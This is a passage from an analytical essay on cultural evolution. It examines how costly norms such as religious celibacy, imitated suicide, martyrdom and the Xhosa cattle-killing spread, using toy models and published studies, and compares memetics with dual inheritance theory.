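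Hanson accepts that selection might reverse the spread of small families and would welcome it, though he finds it suspicious that selection did not rescue the declining empires of Greece and Rome. The comparison is doubtful, because a review of ancient demography that a reader quotes to him suggests that the Roman Empire's population was roughly stable and that only the elite limited their families. Hanson's better argument is that replacement by the Amish or ultra-Orthodox Jews would not stop cultural drift. Their descendants would start with healthier norms, but once they made up most of the population, they would again face little competition from separate cultures. Unless they resisted change better than we do, some of their great-grandchildren might learn from schoolteachers to prefer two-child families.

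## Religious celibacy

Nearly all the major religions have had celibates. People who keep a vow of lifelong celibacy have no children, so new monks, nuns and priests must be recruited from other people's children. No norm can reduce its followers' own fertility more. The biologist Richard Dawkins and the psychologist Susan Blackmore both used celibacy as an example of an idea that spreads even though it disadvantages the people who hold it.

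In the toy model of a small-family norm, celibacy is the case where *d* = 1. A rare norm of celibacy then spreads only if *m* exceeds *v*/(1 − *v*), and it settles at

*q*\* = (1 − *v*) − *v*/*m*

If *v* is the share of learning that comes from parents, celibates can't make up more than 1 − *v* of the population, however much people admire them, because everything children learn from their parents favors having children. Suppose parents supply 60 percent of the learning (*v* = 0.6), and for the rest, a child is four times as likely to learn from any given celibate as from any other given adult (*m* = 3). Then 20 percent of adults end up celibate, and the rest need an average of 2.5 surviving children to keep the population steady.

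Four times as likely is a large difference, but many celibates teach and preach for a living, and their sacrifice may also make them more convincing. Hong and Henrich argued that people take a neighbor's payment to a diviner as a sign of confidence in the diviner. Giving up marriage is a much stronger sign of confidence in a religion.

### Admiring celibacy without practicing it

The toy model assumes that parents teach only their own way of life, but parents can admire celibacy without practicing it. Irish clergy preached that celibate life was superior to married life, according to The Irish Times' *An Irish disease?* A mother of seven who believed them could teach all her children to revere priests, and could be proud if a son became one.

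Esteem for celibacy is thus a separate norm from the practice, and it reduces fertility much less. If one in twenty of the people who hold this norm become celibate, the group has 5 percent fewer children than other people, so *d* is 0.05. With *v* at 0.6, esteem spreads if *m* exceeds 0.075, whereas the practice alone would need an *m* of more than 1.5.

This helps less than it seems to if only the celibates have extra influence, because the one follower in twenty who is celibate must then supply all of it. Each celibate must still be two and a half times as likely to be copied as other adults. But lay followers can also have extra influence, for example if neighbors look up to a family with a son in the priesthood. If each celibate is four times as likely to be copied as other adults, everyone eventually admires celibacy, but only 5 percent of people practice it, so there are still enough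 parents to produce the next generation.

### A church with no laity

The Catholic Church asks celibacy of a small minority and can recruit them from a large laity that has children. The Shakers, a Christian movement that began in England and set up communities in the United States, asked it of all their members. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, they relied on converts and adoption to keep up their numbers, and had nineteen communities at their peak in the mid-1800s. Taylor and Roberts (1977), in *An Analysis of Shaker Education*, write that the Shakers cared for thousands of children, including many orphans and foundlings as well as the sons and daughters of converts.

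Historians usually date the height of the movement to between 1820 and 1860, as Paterwic (2010), in *The History of the Shaker Gathering Order*, explains. It has been shrinking for most of the time since:

| Year | Shakers |
|---|---|
| 1906 | 516 |
| 1916 | 367 |
| 1926 | 192 |
| 1936 | 144 |
| 1943 | 70 |
| 2026 | 2 |

The 1926 figure is from that year's US religious census, *United Society of Believers (Shakers)*, which counted 166 female and 26 male members, and only 15 children under 13. The other figures up to 1943 come from the Association of Statisticians of American Religious Bodies' *United Society of Believers (Shakers)*. Sister June Carpenter, one of the last three Shakers (Enking, 2026, *One of three remaining Shakers has died*), died in November 2026 at the age of 88 (Associated Press, 2026, *Sister June Carpenter, one of the few remaining Shakers, dies in Maine*).

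A celibate community must keep recruiting outsiders. If members stay for forty years on average, a village of 400 needs ten new members a year to maintain its size. The Shaker village at Canterbury, New Hampshire, had about 400 people at its peak, 100 in 1905, and 16 women aged 46 to 83 in 1950, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vanishing Shakers Leave Lasting Legacy*. In 1957, its three eldresses decided to admit no more members.

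Boyd and Richerson mention the Shakers as a sect that failed to recruit followers. This describes the sect's last century better than its first, since the Shakers must have recruited many people to fill nineteen communities. But too few of the children they raised stayed to replace the adults who died or left. Catholic families that produced no priests could still raise children who admired priests, but the Shakers had no such families to recruit from.

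### Do monks help their brothers?

The main rival explanation is that celibacy benefits the celibate's relatives. In 1974, the biologist Robert Trivers suggested that parents might gain by steering a child into celibacy. *Religious celibacy brings inclusive fitness benefits* (Micheletti, Ge and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea among Amdo Tibetans, who farm and herd in western China. The 530 households surveyed had 268 living monks and five nuns. Firstborn sons generally inherit the parents' household and rarely become monks.

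Men with a monk brother had 1.75 times as many children as men whose brothers were all laymen, and about as many as men with no brothers. This is what one would expect if a monk leaves his share of the family's property to his brothers. Women with a monk brother had no more children than other women. Men with a monk son had 1.15 times as many grandchildren as other fathers, even though one of their sons had no children.

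Property does seem to be involved. In *Monks relax sibling competition over parental resources in Tibetan populations*, Zhou, Ge and colleagues (2022) found that boys with an older brother were more likely to become monks, and that men with a monk brother were wealthier than men with only lay brothers. However, families that were already wealthier may have been more willing to send a son. Micheletti and colleagues knew how many yaks each household owned at the time of the survey, but not how many it had owned when the boy left.

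They also built a model to work out who gains from celibacy. If a monk merely stays unmarried, any man nearby may take his place in the competition for wives, and neither the monk nor his parents gain. Celibacy can pay only if it helps his brothers in particular. Let *c* be the reproduction that a boy gives up and *b* the extra reproduction that his brothers gain. His parents are equally related to all their sons, so they gain whenever *b* > *c*. The boy himself gains only when

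*b*(*r* − *k*) > *c*(1 − *k*)

Here *r* is his relatedness to his brothers, and *k* is roughly his relatedness to the local men they compete with, which is close to zero if most men move away. Suppose *k* is zero and a monk would otherwise have had two children. His parents gain if his brothers have more than two extra children between them, but he gains only if they have more than four. Parents should therefore want more monks in the family than their sons do. Having a monk as a brother also helps a man less when most other men have one too, so the model predicts that monks will remain a minority.

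### The dispute over the Tibetan figures

The psychologists von Pein, Harper and Zietsch (2023), in *No evidence that religious celibacy confers inclusive fitness benefits*, argued that even if a monk's brothers have more children, the family may not have more overall. Suppose that men with only lay brothers have one child each and men with a monk for a brother have 1.75. When one son becomes a monk, the sons' total number of children falls from two to 1.75 in a family with two sons, and rises from three to 3.5 only if there are three sons. But the government had limited these families to three children since the late 1980s, and among families with three children, two sons and a daughter are about three times as common as three sons.

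Micheletti, Ge and colleagues (2023) replied in *Studying human culture with small datasets and evolutionary models* that monks are mostly younger sons, who tend to have few children anyway. Younger brothers who were not monks had 0.45 children on average, compared with 1.08 for firstborns. Among 134 firstborn men with exactly one younger brother, those whose brother was a monk had 1.59 times as many children as the others.

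By a rough calculation, two lay brothers would then have 1.53 children between them, and a firstborn with a monk brother would have about 1.7. But the sample includes men born as late as 2000, who were about 17 at the time of the survey, and younger brothers had less time to start families. The gain would disappear if younger brothers eventually had about 60 percent as many children as firstborns, instead of the 42 percent they had so far.

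The critics also doubted the result about grandchildren. Firstborn sons rarely enter monasteries, so a man with only one son was unlikely to have a monk son, and the original comparison mixed families that could easily spare a son with families that could not. The critics thought this would distort the result because women in the sample seemed to have about half as many children as men, which would leave fathers of daughters with fewer grandchildren. They were wrong about the difference between women and men, since the reply gives averages of 1.64 children for women and 1.53 for men. But their request to leave out men with fewer than two sons was reasonable, and Micheletti and colleagues agreed to it.

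Among the 236 men with at least two sons, those with a monk son had 1.14 times as many grandchildren as the others. The estimate had hardly changed, but the margin of error now ran from 14 percent fewer grandchildren to 51 percent more, so the result is compatible with a gain, a loss or no difference. Micheletti and colleagues respond that having a monk son at least does not appear to reduce a man's number of grandchildren. They add that if the practice has reached equilibrium, their model predicts no difference between fathers with and without a monk son. That is correct, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because only a clear loss would count against it.

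Several other objections were less damaging:

- The original paper reported that women with a monk brother-in-law had their first child 1.3 years earlier, and the critics asked why it did not compare numbers of children. The reply does so, and finds that these women had 1.24 times as many.
- The critics objected that the model treats celibacy as if people inherited it genetically. Micheletti and colleagues answer that they used the model to work out who gains from celibacy, not how it spreads. This is a fair defense, but it means the model can't show that families adopted the practice *because* of the gains.
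- Some published figures were impossible. For example, the average age at first birth for all the women was lower than the average for either of the two groups that they made up. Micheletti and colleagues issued corrections.

The full data remain private because publishing them would make 43 percent of the grandfathers identifiable. This is a good reason to withhold them, but outsiders therefore cannot check the main results. There is fairly strong evidence that monks' brothers have more children, but only weak evidence that the monks' parents end up with more grandchildren.

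### Longer lives, land and marriage payments

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Having a monk in the family and all-cause mortality*, looked for another benefit to relatives. They followed 713 Amdo Tibetans aged 50 and over for seven years, during which 54 died. After adjusting for age, wealth and other differences, they found that people with a monk in the household had a 69 percent lower risk of death. Grandparents who live longer can help raise grandchildren, so lower mortality could increase the family's inclusive fitness.

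The difference seems too large for a monk to have caused, especially since he lives in a monastery. The researchers did not measure people's health at the start, and healthier families may have been more likely to send a son to a monastery. The size of the difference is also uncertain, because only 11 of the deaths were in households with monks.

If celibacy reduces competition between brothers or between sisters, it should be most common where that competition is strongest. *Religious celibacy is linked to marriage and wealth transmission practices* (Šaffa, Sherbaji and Mace, 2026) tested this using ethnographic records of 352 societies, 51 of which had some form of lifelong religious celibacy. Celibacy was more common where men had only one wife at a time, and probably also where families passed down land. Monks were more likely than nuns where the groom's family paid for the marriage,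 with a 93 percent probability that the link ran in the predicted direction. The probability was 76 percent for the corresponding link between nuns and payments by the bride's family. Twenty-one of the societies had both monks and nuns and counted toward both results, which made differences between the two harder to detect.

Some individual cases fit well. In the Nepalese village of Sama, where many daughters could not find husbands, 19 percent of the female population became nuns. In early twentieth-century Mongolia, where grooms' families paid for marriages and some men had several wives, up to 40 percent of men were monks. In Thailand, monasticism declined in the 1960s after schooling became compulsory and new jobs made sons less dependent on their parents' property. But compulsory schooling also gave Thai boys new people to learn from, so the decline fits the copying explanation too.

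Many African societies had costly marriages but no monks. Šaffa and colleagues suggest that this was because land was plentiful, so brothers had less reason to compete for it. Religion also matters, because families can use a monastery to reduce competition among their sons only if their religion provides one. Hindu families often paid large dowries but had no Hindu convents to take their daughters. A society's religion accounted for about twice as much of the variation in celibacy as its relatedness to other societies, as measured by language.

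These studies are not independent tests, because the anthropologist Ruth Mace co-wrote all the Tibetan studies and the cross-cultural one. Micheletti and colleagues also cite research on Ireland by a different group, which traced 46 Catholic priests born in County Limerick between 1867 and 1911. The priests tended to come from families with more land than their neighbors, and with more sons than the national average but a similar number of daughters. This fits the idea that families steered sons into the priesthood to avoid dividing the farm. But priests' families would have more sons than average even if every boy in Ireland were equally likely to become a priest, because a family with more sons has more chances to produce one. The research also did not establish whether these families left more descendants.

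### Who becomes a monk, and who decides

Competition over inheritance better explains which son parents send to a monastery. A general admiration for monks would not by itself lead them to keep the eldest at home and send a younger brother.

Tibetan boys usually enter the monastery between the ages of seven and ten, and their parents make the decision or heavily influence it. This counts against the simplest copying explanation, in which young people choose celibacy because they admire celibates. But parents may have learned from others that sending a son is good. The reasons they give include religious merit and a lama's advice about a sick child, as well as poverty and the wish to keep a herd together.

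The region's recent history suggests that this esteem can survive among laypeople. The Chinese government closed the monasteries in 1958, and they began to reopen only in the late 1970s. Families soon started sending sons again. Micheletti and colleagues think parents returned to their old strategy. That would have required parents to remember the strategy and keep respecting monks during the twenty years when nobody could become one.

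Whether celibacy is maladaptive can depend on whose fitness we consider. According to the figures in the reply, a younger brother who becomes a monk has 0.45 fewer children, and his elder brother has about 0.64 more. The parents gain because they are equally related to both sons' children. The monk loses because, at a relatedness of one-half, his brother's extra children count for only 0.32. But a boy of eight may have had no real alternative, so it makes more sense to ask whether the parents' behavior is maladaptive. It probably isn't, or is only slightly.

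Adult converts are much harder to explain by benefits to relatives. In the decade before 1988, three men and a woman in their twenties and thirties joined the Shaker community in Maine. Nobody sent them, and there is no sign that their families gained anything. Some earlier converts had more to lose because they brought their children. A couple who joined with three children gave up any later children and, if all three stayed, any grandchildren.

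## Imitated suicide, martyrdom and collective self-destruction

A nun has no children, but she can teach for fifty years. Someone who dies for a belief, or in imitation of another person's death, loses any further chance to have children or to teach. A practice that kills its followers must therefore spread by other means, such as news of the deaths or the efforts of people who admire the dead.

### Suicides after a celebrity's death

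Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues (2020), in *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide*, pooled 14 studies of suicide rates after media reports of a celebrity's death by suicide. Suicides rose 13 percent (confidence interval 8 to 18 percent) over the following weeks, usually about four. General reporting about suicide had no measurable effect.

Suicides do not always increase after a celebrity dies by suicide. *Patterns of suicide mortality in England and Wales* found no apparent increase in those countries after the death of the American actor Robin Williams, although three studies of other populations did find one.

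At the 2005 US suicide rate of about 11 per 100,000 people a year, a 13 percent rise lasting four weeks would mean roughly one additional death per million people. That is more than 300 deaths in a country the size of the US, but it would produce only very weak natural selection. Henrich and McElreath regard imitated suicide as a by-product of two generally useful habits, copying prestigious people and copying people like oneself. Because these habits help people learn thousands of useful things, they can easily persist despite such a small loss.

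### Copying or shared distress?

A rise in suicides after a celebrity's death could reflect grief among fans rather than imitation, or it might consist of deaths that would soon have happened anyway. *The Cultural Dynamics of Copycat Suicide* (Mesoudi, 2009) reviews evidence that the news does not merely bring deaths forward. If it did, suicides should later fall below their usual rate, and they do not. The increase is also larger when there is more coverage, though more coverage might also cause more grief. The strongest sign of imitation is that, in the pooled studies, deaths by the same method rose by 30 percent when reports said how the celebrity had died. Grief alone would not explain this.

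Clusters in a single school or hospital are harder to interpret. Researchers estimate that about 2 percent of suicides among Americans aged 15 to 19 belong to clusters that chance can't explain, and as many as 13 percent in some states. The psychologist Thomas Joiner suggested that people at high risk may end up in the same places. A psychiatric ward, for example, could have several suicides in a year without any patient imitating another.

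Mesoudi simulated two possible causes of suicide clusters, using 1,000 individuals in 100 groups of ten. In one version, each suicide raised the risk for the rest of the group in the next round. In another, nobody copied anyone, but members of a group had similar risks to begin with. Strong copying mostly produced bursts, in which one group had many suicides for a few rounds and then returned to normal. Similarity mostly produced groups whose rates were high throughout. Copying is therefore a more likely explanation when a school's suicide rate is ordinary before and after a cluster than when it is always high.

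The test isn't conclusive. When Mesoudi made the groups very different from one another and everyone within a group alike, all ten runs contained clusters in both place and time, even without copying. The simulations also leave out sudden local misfortunes, such as a factory closure, which could cause a burst of suicides in one town without any imitation. To rule that out, researchers would need to know whether the people who died had known each other or heard about the earlier deaths, and whether others who lost their jobs were at equal risk.

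### Why the deaths don't multiply

Mesoudi also simulated news of suicides that reaches everyone. The outcome depends mainly on how many further deaths each death causes. In one run with 1,000 people, the risk of suicide started at 0.5 percent per round on average, and each suicide raised everyone's risk by another 0.5 percentage points. Each death therefore led to about five more, and soon almost everyone was dying in every round. This could continue only because the program replaced everyone who died.

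When each suicide raised the risk by only a tenth, it led to about 0.5 further suicides on average, and the bursts faded. They also faded when only celebrities had influence. Each celebrity suicide caused about 25 others, but only one person in a hundred was a celebrity, so the average across all suicides was about 0.25.

Mesoudi calls the runaway case highly unrealistic, and the pooled studies support this. Few people who die by suicide are famous, and general reporting of suicide has no measurable effect on later suicides, so news of the average suicide must cause far fewer than one further death. Imitation can add to suicides that have other causes but can't sustain a chain of deaths by itself.

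### Young men in Micronesia

Imitation might have larger effects in small communities where people know one another. According to figures from Francis Hezel, a Jesuit priest, the suicide rate in the Pacific islands of Micronesia rose from 4.3 per 100,000 people a year in 1960–63 to 28.2 in 1980–83. Rubinstein (1983), in *Epidemic Suicide Among Micronesian Adolescents*, found that the increase was concentrated among males aged 15 to 24. He thought it was specific to the first generation to grow up after the Second World War.

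Before the war, teenage boys had worked with their wider kin to provide food for the village. Rubinstein (1995), in *Love and Suffering*, argues that the cash economy weakened these larger family groups and left young men without their support. He also describes suicide as having become a culturally patterned response to anger and shame within the family, and considers whether young people were imitating each other. These explanations are compatible, since social change may have left many young men in distress and imitation may have made suicide a common response to it. However, a whole generation experienced the same changes, so the rise in the suicide rate isn't enough to determine how much imitation contributed. Coulter (2022) recounts other researchers' criticisms of Hezel and Rubinstein's work.

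*The evolution of epidemic suicide on Guam*, a study of a neighboring island, has better evidence of imitation because it reports contagion after a particular event, the suicide of a respected politician. It found that this contagion strongly affected the pattern of later deaths. Even there, contagion was one of several causes, along with others such as migration from elsewhere in Micronesia.

These deaths reduced genetic fitness much more than deaths in old age would have, because many of the young men had not yet had children. But even at its height, the Micronesian suicide epidemic killed about 34 people a year across all the islands.

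### How a martyr's death can persuade

A martyr's death can spread a belief as well as the act of dying for it. In 2009, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed that people guard against lies by looking for "credibility-enhancing displays", actions that would make little sense for someone who didn't hold the belief they profess. If a guide says the ice on a lake is safe, you might wonder whether he only wants his fee, but you will probably believe him if he walks across it with his own children.

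A woman who dies rather than renounce her religion gives strong evidence that she believes it, but not that it is true. Henrich's model shows how sacrifices and beliefs can sustain each other. Seeing others make sacrifices for a belief persuades people to adopt it, which leads them to make sacrifices themselves.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sect has 10,000 members and ten of them die publicly for their faith. If each death wins three converts, the sect gains 30 members and loses ten. But if each martyr would have converted one person by living longer, a death must win more than two converts to leave the sect larger than it would otherwise have been. The other 9,990 members can revere the martyrs and still have as many children as anyone else, much as Catholic parents could revere celibate priests.

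It is hard to tell how often martyrs' deaths have persuaded others. Religions that survived persecution remember their martyrs, while a sect whose martyrs impressed nobody may have left no one to write about them. Looking only at the surviving religions would make martyrdom seem more persuasive than it is.

Another theory is that making personal sacrifices for a religion shows loyalty to it, so that other members will trust and help whoever makes them. This explains fasting better than martyrdom, because a dead person can't benefit from being trusted, though their family might.

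### Support for suicide attacks

People might support martyrdom because of religious teaching or out of loyalty to their group. Ginges, Hansen and Norenzayan (2009), in *Religion and Support for Suicide Attacks*, tried to separate these explanations by comparing private prayer with attendance at services. In two surveys of Palestinians, support for suicide attacks rose with how often people attended services but not with how often they prayed. An experiment that reminded Israeli settlers of either prayer or attendance gave a similar result. So did a survey of six religions in six countries, which measured willingness to die for one's religion combined with hostility to outsiders.

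Ginges and colleagues conclude that commitment to the group matters more than devotion. Liddle, Machluf and Shackelford, in *Understanding suicide terrorism*, object that the test of religious belief was conceptually flawed. Frequency of prayer is an imperfect measure of belief, since someone can pray five times a day without believing that attackers go to heaven.

The results are also compatible with ordinary social learning, since people in a congregation can hear martyrs praised and see that their neighbors agree, as well as become attached to the group. The studies measured only support, which is far more common than taking part.

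### Relatives, groups and coercion

Martyrdom might help the martyr's brothers and sisters raise more children if neighbors honor the family with money or good marriages. But to outweigh the genetic loss, they would need more than two additional children for each one the martyr gave up, as a monk's brothers would. That seems a lot to expect from such honors, and the studies of attitudes don't show that it happens.

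Benefits to the group are easier to imagine. Suppose ten members of a group of 1,000 die defending it, and every member would otherwise have had two children. If victory lets the survivors have 2 percent more children, the group gains about 40 children and loses 20. Its norm of self-sacrifice might then spread as it defeats or absorbs its neighbors. But a member who stays at home gets the same benefit without the risk, so sacrifice can still be genetically maladaptive for the people who make it.

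Coercion can leave people with no better alternative to apparent self-sacrifice. A prisoner whose captors would have killed him anyway loses no descendants by refusing to recant. A recruit whose commanders will shoot him for refusing to attack may have no better choice than to go. In both cases, apparent devotion may be weak evidence of what the person had learned to value.

### The Xhosa cattle-killing

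In 1856, in what is now the Eastern Cape of South Africa, a teenage girl named Nongqawuse said that two strangers had spoken to her by a river and given the names of men long dead. They said the whole Xhosa nation would rise from the dead if people stopped planting crops and killed their cattle, which witchcraft had defiled. According to *The Central Beliefs of the Xhosa Cattle-Killing* (Peires, 1987), people killed about 400,000 cattle in thirteen months, 40,000 Xhosa starved to death, and at least 40,000 more left home to look for food. Daily Dispatch's *Disease and dispossession the catalyst behind great cattle killing* (2026) gives a range of 300,000 to 400,000 cattle.

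The believers built new cattle pens and grain pits for the abundance they expected, and one chief looked forward to being young again. They did not expect to die, although colonial historians often described the episode as mass delusion or suicide, as eNCA's *Colonial narratives* notes.

Bulls on a European ship had brought a cattle disease called lungsickness to the region in 1853. It killed over 100,000 Xhosa cattle, and a chief named Phatho lost 2,400 of his 2,500. Killing a cow is a much smaller sacrifice if she will probably die within the year. The historian J. J. Klaas argues that people killed their cattle to try to stop the disease from spreading.

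Lungsickness clearly contributed to the cattle-killing. Peires (1986), in *'Soft' Believers and 'Hard' Unbelievers in the Xhosa Cattle-Killing*, reports that the disease never reached the one chiefdom that refused entirely to take part. Another chief, Feni, resisted for almost a year and began killing only when his own herd fell ill, although the prophecies had by then failed several times. But the Mfengu, neighbors of the Xhosa and allies of the British, lost as many as 90 percent of their cattle or more, and almost none of them joined. Circumstances made people receptive to the prophecy but did not produce the behavior everywhere, and a cattle disease does not explain why people also stopped planting.

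### Conquest, plots and pressure

The Xhosa had been resisting colonial expansion for nearly eighty years. In the war of 1850–53, British troops burned their crops and seized their cattle. Afterwards the new governor, Sir George Grey, set magistrates over the chiefs. Peires thinks defeat and poverty made people ready to believe that the world was about to be renewed. But losing land doesn't neatly predict who joined, since three of the chiefs who led the cattle-killing had lost none in that war.

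Grey blamed the chiefs, who he said had planned the famine to start a war. Many Xhosa have blamed Grey for tricking their ancestors. Peires rejects both theories. The colony certainly benefited, though, and it gave almost all the remaining Xhosa land to settlers and its African allies. Peires emphasizes that the prophecies combined Xhosa ideas about sacrifice and ancestors with the Christian idea of resurrection.

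Parts of Peires's account are disputed. He identifies Nongqawuse's uncle and spokesman, Mhlakaza, as a former servant of an Anglican archdeacon, which would help explain the Christian elements. Davies (2007) calls this identification a delusion in *Raising the dead*. Peires also relies on an 1888 newspaper account by the Xhosa writer W. W. Gqoba. Bradford and Qotole describe in *A great debate* how other contributors to the newspaper challenged that account at the time.

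The Xhosa king, Sarhili, supported the prophecies, and his prestige helped them spread. But people weren't simply following their leaders. Some told a missionary that they didn't care what their chiefs thought, and chiefs who opposed the killing lost most of their followers to relatives who supported it.

Believers also pressured everyone else to kill their cattle. The dead were supposed to rise in August 1856, and when they didn't, Nongqawuse and Mhlakaza blamed the people who still had cattle. The prophecy failed again in November, January and February, and each failure gave believers another reason to threaten those who refused. Some people killed their cattle because relatives threatened them with spears. If everyone had obeyed at once, the prophecy's failure would have been obvious much sooner.

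Peires estimates that about 85 percent of men were believers. He inferred this from the fall in the number of men in seven badly affected chiefdoms during 1857, so he counted nearly everyone who died or left as a believer. Some may have been unbelievers who lost their food to their neighbors. Other unbelievers did well and bought plows, wagons and oxen. Nobody has compared how many descendants believers and unbelievers had, but so many people starved to death that killing the cattle was almost certainly maladaptive for those who could have kept their herds and fields.

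### How deadly can a belief be?

A pathogen that kills quickly has less time to infect anyone else. If faster growth inside the body makes it both more infectious and more deadly, the most successful strain may be of intermediate deadliness. A similar trade-off applies to beliefs. As with the remedies that sick people copy, the average number of converts per believer is the number each believer makes per year divided by the yearly rate at which believers die or give up the belief. A rare belief spreads only if this average is greater than 1.

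Suppose a harmless belief lasts twenty years in each person, so it loses 5 percent of its followers a year, and each believer makes 0.08 converts a year, or 1.6 in total. If the belief also kills 5 percent of its followers each year, the total falls to 0.8 and the belief dies out. The deadly version would need more than 0.10 converts per believer each year to spread at all, and 0.16 to match the harmless version's total of 1.6. If deaths don't help to persuade people, any less deadly version of the belief will do better.

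The limit is much weaker when the dead continue to persuade people, as martyrs may. Similarly, anthrax spores can infect animals long after the first victim has died. The limit is also weak when those who teach a belief don't die for it themselves, or die only after decades of teaching it. Books can preserve a belief that has no living followers. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit argues that the limit fails for culture carried by AI systems.

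The limit also does not prevent a single disaster, because it concerns whether a belief can last, and the cattle-killing was over in thirteen months. A belief can spread through a population before its effects appear, especially if the harm comes from a famine that begins only when the stored food runs out.

A deadly belief can die out and arise again from milder ones. Around 1818, a Xhosa prophet named Nxele told people to kill their red cattle and destroy their corn, and promised that the dead would rise. In the early 1850s, the prophet Mlanjeni demanded the sacrifice of yellow and dun-colored cattle. Nongqawuse's followers already knew these ideas when she extended the order to every animal. The killing stopped in 1857, but prophecies about the redeemer her followers had expected continued into the twentieth century.

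## Whether cultural variants pursue their own replication

Cold viruses make people cough because viruses with that effect reached more people than viruses without it. Some writers think beliefs and customs can acquire features in the same way. If they are right, a custom such as celibacy can spread without benefiting the people who follow it or their relatives, as long as it has features that lead others to adopt it.

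The best-known version of this idea comes from *The Selfish Gene* (Dawkins 1976). Dawkins was dissatisfied with biologists who looked for a biological advantage in every human institution. He argued that natural selection acts on any replicator, meaning anything that copies itself or leads others to copy it, as long as some versions leave more surviving copies than others. Genes are replicators, and Dawkins proposed that tunes, ideas, fashions and ways of making pots are too. He named these cultural replicators memes. Successful replicators last, multiply and produce accurate copies. For memes, he thought multiplying mattered much more than how long any one copy lasts. A tune in one person's head disappears when that person dies, but the tune survives if other people have learned it.

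A gene competes with alternative versions that could occupy the same place on a chromosome. Dawkins saw no equivalent for memes, and suggested that they compete for people's time and attention instead. In one of his examples, quoted by the Indian online-course provider NPTEL, he writes that a gene for celibacy is doomed, but "a meme for celibacy can be successful in the meme pool". New Statesman's *Reviewing politics* (2007) suggests that this is because celibate priests can devote all their time to passing on memes. In the Times Higher Education Supplement (1999), Blackmore applied the same reasoning to mothers with few children, who also have more time to spread their ideas.

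### Memes or learners?

This is close to the dual inheritance argument, but memeticists focus on which features of celibacy lead people to copy it, while dual inheritance theorists focus on who learns from whom and why learners prefer some people or ideas to others.

The second approach explains more about celibacy. Catholics and Shakers both taught it, but only the Catholics had lay families to raise new recruits. Dawkins could reply that memes survive in groups, as he thought the parts of an organized church do, and that Catholic celibacy is grouped with a norm of lay parenthood. That is a fair description, but to predict which church will last, we would still need to know how much children learn from parents and how much from priests. *A meme at Eton*, Prospect's review of a book by Blackmore, argues that memes lack the clear rules of transmission that genes have, which makes it harder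 to make testable predictions about them. Blackmore's book partly changed the reviewer's mind.

Boyd and Richerson write that learning from people other than parents allows "considerable scope for the evolution of selfish memes". They accept that customs can spread even when they harm their followers, but they do not think customs must resemble genes to do so. They reject the view that culture consists of gene-like particles that arise by blind mutation.

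In *Gene and Meme*, Blackmore (2024) sees a larger difference between the theories. She argues that dual inheritance theorists still treat culture as an adaptation that ultimately benefits genes, whereas memes evolve for their own benefit. She thinks language began as a kind of parasite and only later became useful to its speakers. The two sides thus disagree about where the capacity for culture came from. This matters less for celibacy, since both agree that the earliest culture was probably good for genetic fitness and that some later customs are not.

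### Must ideas resemble genes?

One objection to memetics is that culture has no clear units. A symphony might be one meme, or each movement might be. Dawkins answered that a meme is whatever people copy accurately enough for selection to act on it. A phrase from Beethoven's Ninth Symphony qualified once a broadcaster used it as a call sign. Blackmore counts anything that people copy as a meme, whatever its size. This answers the objection, but it makes memes exist by definition, so their existence is not evidence that any of them evolved to spread.

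McElreath and Henrich give a better answer, which is that evolution does not require discrete units or accurate copying. They describe a model by Boyd and Richerson in which each learner observes two adults, makes some mistakes, and adopts the average of what they seem to do. Let *V* be the variance among adults, a measure of how much they differ, and *ε* the variance of learners' errors. The variance in the next generation is

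*V*′ = ½(*V* + *ε*)

Averaging alone halves the variance every generation until everyone is the same. When learners make errors, the variance instead settles at *ε*, where errors create new differences as fast as averaging removes them.

Suppose the trait is the number of children people think proper, and learners' errors are as likely to be too high as too low, with a standard deviation of one child. People's ideals will then also have a standard deviation of one child. If learners choose to copy adults who want half a child fewer than average, the next generation's average falls by half a child. The norm has evolved even though nobody copied a discrete unit and few people copied accurately.

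New variants need not arise blindly either. Boyd and Richerson stress that inventions, unlike mutations, are usually meant as improvements, and Blackmore agrees that evolution doesn't require blind variation. But when people design a variant deliberately, it is harder to infer from its features that selection shaped it. If a preacher invents a doctrine to win converts, its persuasiveness may not result from past selection at all. *Cultural Selection* argues that we can explain well-adapted culture without cultural selection, and emphasizes human agency.

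### Do people copy ideas or reconstruct them?

The cognitive scientist Dan Sperber raised a deeper objection in *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000). He argued that a chain of events can link very similar cultural items without anyone having copied them in the way memetics requires. Blackmore describes his example of two drawings, a scribble and a slightly crooked five-pointed star, which people try to copy in turn, each working from the previous person's drawing. The scribble gets less and less like the original, while the star tends to become more regular because people recognize it and draw the star they already know. The later stars resemble each other because people share an idea of a star, not because each person copied the last drawing faithfully.

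If most culture works like the star, selection among variants explains little of it. *The Trouble with Memes* takes roughly this view, calling accurate transmission of cultural information "the exception, not the rule".

According to Blackmore, the philosopher Maarten Boudry replies that what matters is whether the learner receives something new. If a pupil already wants two children, a teacher's remark only reminds her of the idea. But a pupil who learns from the teacher that two is the proper number has acquired a norm, even though she already had to know about numbers and families to understand it. This is a good reply when groups differ in their norms, because knowledge that everyone shares can't by itself explain the difference.

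A population can also preserve a tradition that individuals copy badly. McElreath and Henrich describe a 2002 model by Henrich and Boyd in which learners combine information from several people and favor the majority, which cancels out many of their errors. As an invented example, suppose everyone in a village follows one of two burial customs, but observers mistake either custom for the other one time in five. If each learner copies one neighbor, only 54 percent of the village follows the original custom after five generations, and the share keeps falling toward half. If each learner instead observes five neighbors and follows the majority, the share settles at about 85 percent. A village that started with the other custom would retain it equally well.

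This defense depends on conformist bias, for which Mercier and Morin found no decisive evidence. But reconstruction can itself preserve differences, as in Henrich and Boyd's model of "small" and "large" family ideals.

Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015), in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, argue that both processes occur and that their importance varies from one part of culture to another. Parents mostly choose a baby's name from existing ones and leave it unchanged, which is much like selection. People seldom retell Cinderella word for word, but they keep recreating the pumpkin coach and the wicked stepmother, perhaps because these are easy to remember.

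Their distinction suggests a test, because selection can spread only variants that somebody already holds, whereas reconstruction can make a variant common where nobody held it before. If people tended to turn whatever they heard into a small-family norm, that norm should have appeared even where everyone praised large families. In Europe, births fell later where people spoke languages further from French, which suggests that many couples needed to learn the norm from someone else.

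### Measuring cultural success

To claim that selection favors one cultural variant over another, researchers need a measure of success, and they disagree about what to count. Ramsey and De Block (2015), in *Is cultural fitness hopelessly confused?*, defend the idea of cultural fitness against critics who think it can't be made coherent. They imagine a T-shirt design that exists as drawings and computer files. A factory prints many shirts but sells only 5 percent. Then a film director wears one in interviews, and each of the director's fans buys twenty. Someone measuring the design's success could count drawings, shirts or people.

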